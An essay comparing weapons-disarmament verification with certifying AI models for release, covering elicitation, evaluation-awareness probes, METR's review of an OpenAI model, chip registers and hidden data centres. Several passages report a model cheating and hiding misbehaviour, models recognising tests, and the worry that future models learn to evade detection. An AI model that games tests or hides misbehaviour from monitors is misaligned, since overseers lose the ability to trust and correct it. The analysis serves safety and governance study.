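A model's failure on a test is more convincing if testers have given it every advantage, which is called elicitation. They might provide better tools, more time and a version without refusals, as OpenAI did for METR. For the weapons claim, they could use trained biologists instead of novices. If biologists with an unfiltered model did no better than biologists without one on tasks that were hard even for them, the model would be less likely to help novices with the same tasks. The developer would still need some trials with novices, because a model may tell a novice things that every biologist already knows.

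Testers can also check their own methods. Polio laboratories look for other gut viruses in sewage to check that their sampling works. A developer could train a harmless ability into a model, make the model hide it, and see whether testers who don't know about it can find it. If they miss it half the time, they shouldn't put much trust in a test that finds no dangerous ability. Even if they find it reliably, that would be only partly reassuring, since a real ability might be harder to find than a planted one.

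Outside evaluators reduce the risk that a company will choose easy tests or favourable scoring. In its report, for example, METR published all three figures and explained why it didn't trust them. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

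Evidence from inside a model may help developers check whether it recognises tests and whether that affects its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes training a simple detector, called a probe, on the internal activity of each of six models. At its best, each probe scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore represented the difference in some form, though this doesn't show that they acted on it. Other researchers have altered these internal signals and found that models became more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. A developer could repeat its safety tests with the signal suppressed. If the model behaved the same way, the developer would have more reason to trust the original results. But suppressing the signal might also change something else, so this test can only be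 part of the evidence.

Monitoring after release gives the developer evidence from real users, including people who try things no tester thought of. It could reveal that a filter fails in a certain language, for example, and the developer could then repair it. Monitoring is most useful when each failure does limited harm and failures are common enough to notice. It is much less useful for the weapons claim, because a single failure could be catastrophic, and the developer can't take back what a user has already learned. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't monitor most of its use.

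METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour, because a company that can catch cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse. The polio commission reasoned similarly when it took the discovery of vaccine-derived viruses as a sign that health workers would have found wild ones. But catching obvious misbehaviour doesn't show that OpenAI would catch a model that was better at hiding it. METR worries that if future models seem to misbehave much less, they may only have learned to evade detection. It thinks testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to rule this out, and that ordinary tests before release would not be enough.

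## Whether a disarmament standard can govern AI deployment

Weapons inspectors and AI developers face similar enough problems that a government might want one standard for both. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Certifying that a state has disarmed and approving an AI system for release both mean certifying an absence, of weapons in one case and of dangerous behaviour in the other.
2. In both cases, the party that wants the certificate knows more than the people checking it.
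3. In both cases, a false certificate could do great harm that is hard to reverse.
4. Decisions that are alike in these ways should have the same burden of proof and the same threshold.

If all this is right, a company should have to prove that its model is safe, and prove it as firmly as Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed.

### Testing the premises

AI deployment only loosely fits the premise that certification means proving absence. When an authority certifies that a country has disarmed, any remaining weapons already exist, and a complete search would find them. A model's behaviour depends on what people ask it and which tools they connect to it, so a release certificate is partly a forecast. It can turn out wrong even if the testers made no mistake about the model. For example, advice that was harmless at release may become dangerous if a company starts selling cheap equipment for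 making DNA.

In both cases, the party seeking certification knows more than the party judging it. Iraqi officials could have asked their own officers what became of the anthrax. But an AI developer, though it knows how it trained its model, may not know what the model can do, which matters most. A regulator therefore has to guard against honest mistakes as well as lies, and cannot rely on insiders to reveal a danger that nobody in the company has noticed. However, the developer can produce new evidence by running the model again, whereas Iraq could not re-examine anthrax it had poured into the ground.

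If inspectors wrongly certify a country as disarmed and later find 20 shells, they can still destroy the shells. With an AI model, how hard the harm is to reverse depends on how the company releases it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back advice the model has already given. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies.

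*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. By the paper's count, 50 to 100 existing models were trained with more computing than the treaty would allow. Because many of these models have published weights, the treaty would not try to stop people using them and would ban only large amounts of further training.

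Even if the first three premises were entirely true, the fourth would be wrong about the threshold, which depends on how the harm of a false certificate compares with the harm of a wrongful refusal. Disarmament has no single threshold either, since the United States could tolerate a few hidden Soviet missiles but nobody should tolerate a hidden stock of smallpox.

### What the differences change

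A weapons stock is finite and already made, so inspectors can compare what a state produced with what it destroyed. An AI system's uses are open-ended and mostly in the future, so its developer has to rely on tests, on how it built the system and on what happens after release. This evidence goes out of date when the company retrains the model or gives it new tools, while evidence that a shell was destroyed remains valid. An authority therefore needs different evidence for AI, and high confidence is harder to reach. It can expect to refuse approval more often, but the difficulty doesn't justify accepting weaker proof.

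The threshold depends on how much harm each error would do. If a false certificate would be fifty times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is about 98 per cent. If the company hosts the model and could withdraw it in time to prevent four-fifths of the harm from a false certificate, the threshold falls to about 91 per cent, just as monitoring can lower it for a state. It stays at about 98 per cent if the company publishes the weights.

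Refusing to deploy a model usually does less harm than keeping a country under sanctions, partly because many people can use an older model in the meantime. This raises the threshold of proof for deployment. A model that could bring forward a cure for a common cancer by a year would be an exception.

The burden of proof also depends on who suffers from a refusal. Iraqi civilians suffered because of doubts that they had not caused and could not resolve. A developer chose to build its model and expects to profit from it, so it is fairer to decide against the developer when doubt remains.

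One argument for this burden is weaker for AI, though. Iraq had used chemical weapons, so inspectors could presume it still had them, but a new model may never have been dangerous. A regulator could therefore require full proof only when tests suggest a dangerous ability or cannot rule one out. Some companies already take a similar approach when deciding which models need stricter safeguards.

### One release under three standards

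Suppose a company has trained a model that plans chemistry experiments and wants to release it to the public. The main danger is that it might help someone make a nerve agent.

Under a literal rule of full accounting, the company would have to list everything the model can do and reconcile that list with its training data. This works for uranium because the uranium-235 that enters a plant must either leave it or still be there. No similar conservation law connects training data with abilities. The company could remove every document about nerve agents, and the model might still work out a recipe from ordinary chemistry textbooks. Since nobody could complete the account, the authority would have to refuse every model, including one that only planned school experiments.

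The company could still list the copies of its weights and the people with access to them. An unexplained copy would be a good reason to withhold the certificate. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so even a perfect match between the list and the servers would not prove that nobody had taken a copy.

A rule modelled on polio might make the company wait two years without detecting any misuse. If nobody outside the company used the model in that time, the lack of misuse would show very little. If one person in 10,000 would try to make a weapon with the model, a trial with 500 chemists would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including such a person, even if chemists were no more trustworthy than anyone else. A release to 10 million people would include about 1,000. The wait would also start again whenever the company changed the model, so it would never end if the company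 made updates every two months. A short trial is still worth running, because it could reveal common faults, such as a filter that fails in French.

A graded verdict with monitoring suits AI deployment better. The authority could certify one version of the model, on the company's own servers, for registered users and with no connection to laboratory equipment. It would suspend the certificate if the company changed the model, added a tool, lost a copy of the weights or stopped monitoring. If the authority had to be 91 per cent sure that the model was safe before allowing hosting, and 98 per cent sure before allowing publication of the weights, then at 95 per cent it would allow only hosting.

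That verdict depends on monitoring that detects misuse in time. A user could get a working recipe in one evening, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not take it away. If monitoring and withdrawal would prevent only a tenth of the harm, a false certificate would still be 45 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. The threshold would then be almost 98 per cent, and the authority should also refuse to let the company host the model.

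### Counting chips instead of judging behaviour

Disarmament methods are much more useful if governments agree to limit AI training, because they can count the chips used for it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. This makes it feasible to track new chips from the factory.

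Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The strictest limit, in the MIRI draft, is 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The loosest limits are a thousand times higher.

Under the MIRI draft, anyone planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the burden would fall on the developer. States would also have to move into declared data centres every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of these clusters that lists the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90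 days.

The largest clusters are expected to be on the register from the first day, but the paper's timetable puts the smallest ones in the second year, so the first register is evidently not expected to be complete.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the IAEA's idea of a correct and complete declaration to computing. A declaration would be correct if the state had used its chips as it claimed, and complete if it included every large cluster and every large job run on those clusters. A state could therefore break the agreement by running a secret training job overnight on chips that inspectors had already counted, a problem that doesn't arise with a store of shells they have counted and sealed.

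A state that wants to cheat will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of noticing a secret job in a declared data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build a hidden one. The detection probability for the whole agreement is then about 30 per cent.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical and use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It will probably be possible to evade the technical layers until engineers solve several research problems, so an early agreement would depend heavily on people being willing to talk. *Verification methods for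 international AI agreements* (2024) describes the simpler precaution of keeping inspectors at data centres all the time.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes more optimistically that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

Baker and colleagues give 90 per cent as an example of sufficient confidence that a state is complying. At that level, issuing a certificate would be justified only if a false certificate was less than nine times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Scher and colleagues think the training they want to ban could lead to human extinction, so they would presumably put the ratio far higher.

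### Undeclared data centres

The research organisation Epoch AI has produced the nearest thing to a material balance for AI chips, tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who used this data, think investigators could trace all but about a million of the chips. That is about 5 per cent of the total, twice the share of plutonium missing from the American accounts. A million chips as powerful as the H100 would fill ten data centres of 100,000 chips each.

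This gap is weak evidence that any government is hiding chips from a future treaty. Most owners had no duty to report what they bought, and smugglers had their own reasons for secrecy. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Companies also throw away chips that fail. The MIRI draft suggests having governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, which would avoid the kind of problem Iraq created by destroying weapons in secret.

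But a state could break the agreement with only a small part of the missing million. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long a cluster would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how visible an unconcealed cluster would be.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the limit | How visible it would be |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Satellites can see the site and its cooling plant. |
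| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Satellites can usually still identify it by its cooling plant. |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Its cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket. |
| 100 | About 4 months | It fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. |

Evidence on how well satellites can detect data centres is limited and comes mainly from one program. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state could also disguise its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

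Large clusters might be revealed by their electricity use, but a determined state might be able to keep one off the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce power on that scale.

A state evading an AI treaty might even put its computing cluster under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that power and cooling would be manageable for 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, interruptions came about every three hours, and technicians can't easily replace a cable inside a sealed underwater capsule. Satellites might also spot the construction, and investigators could track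 the few ships able to lay the power cables. They judged an underground or disguised building on land more likely, but did not rule out an undersea one.

A state could instead spread the training across many clusters that are each too small to declare. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would take tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, some of whom might report it. The argument depends on governments finding nearly all existing chips when the agreement begins. The million untraced chips make that doubtful, although governments could demand sales records that a private research group cannot.

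### The sceptics' case

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology will settle these problems, because better analysis of inspection data makes spying easier as well as making cheating easier to detect. To check that a training run stayed below the limit, inspectors may need to know how a laboratory connects its chips and what it runs on them. This information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how the laboratory does its most valuable work. The country therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires still more access.

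The same dispute arose over nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of a full ban had argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible but depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

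Opponents of an AI agreement could use undersea data centres in the same way. Teague and colleagues reasonably suggest answering them by working out what the evasion would cost and what other traces it would leave. This can show that a hiding place is unlikely, but it won't satisfy anyone who insists on certainty.

Daley also warns that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. This is a serious problem for any inspectorate that relies on the register, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete seven forbidden runs between two updates. Even a whistleblower who came forward within a month could be too late.

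These objections are strongest against an agreement that needs a complete declaration. Daley considers a more modest one, in which the United States and China would tell each other about large training runs without capping them. Missing a small run would matter less under it. But a country that expected a lasting lead would have little reason to give its rival any warning, whatever inspection system was in place.

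Current diplomacy is even more modest. The White House said that a new US-China dialogue on AI, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would meet by November 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might set up a way to notify each other of serious incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive rules.

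### How a halt would end

Even a complete register of chips would not show that the AI systems trained on them were safe. Baker and colleagues warn that a model can comply with a technical rule, such as a limit on training operations, without meeting the rule's aim. Such a limit also becomes less useful as training methods improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, 1,000 chips will be able to do in three years what takes 27,000 now, so clusters too small to declare could become dangerous while a state's register remained accurate. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as chips.

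The draft would keep its limits until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, so someone would eventually have to certify that development could safely continue. Possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Inspectors can't count these the way they count chips. The draft's governing council, initially the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so either country could prolong the halt by refusing to agree, much as one permanent member of the Security Council could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place.

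Scher and colleagues accept that the halt might last for decades and that people would lose the benefits of better AI in the meantime. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the halt, but they leave the exact conditions for ending it open. Iraq had been under sanctions for nine years before the Security Council asked for a precise list of what the country still had to do. Negotiators could avoid a similar delay by agreeing, before a halt begins, on what evidence would end it.
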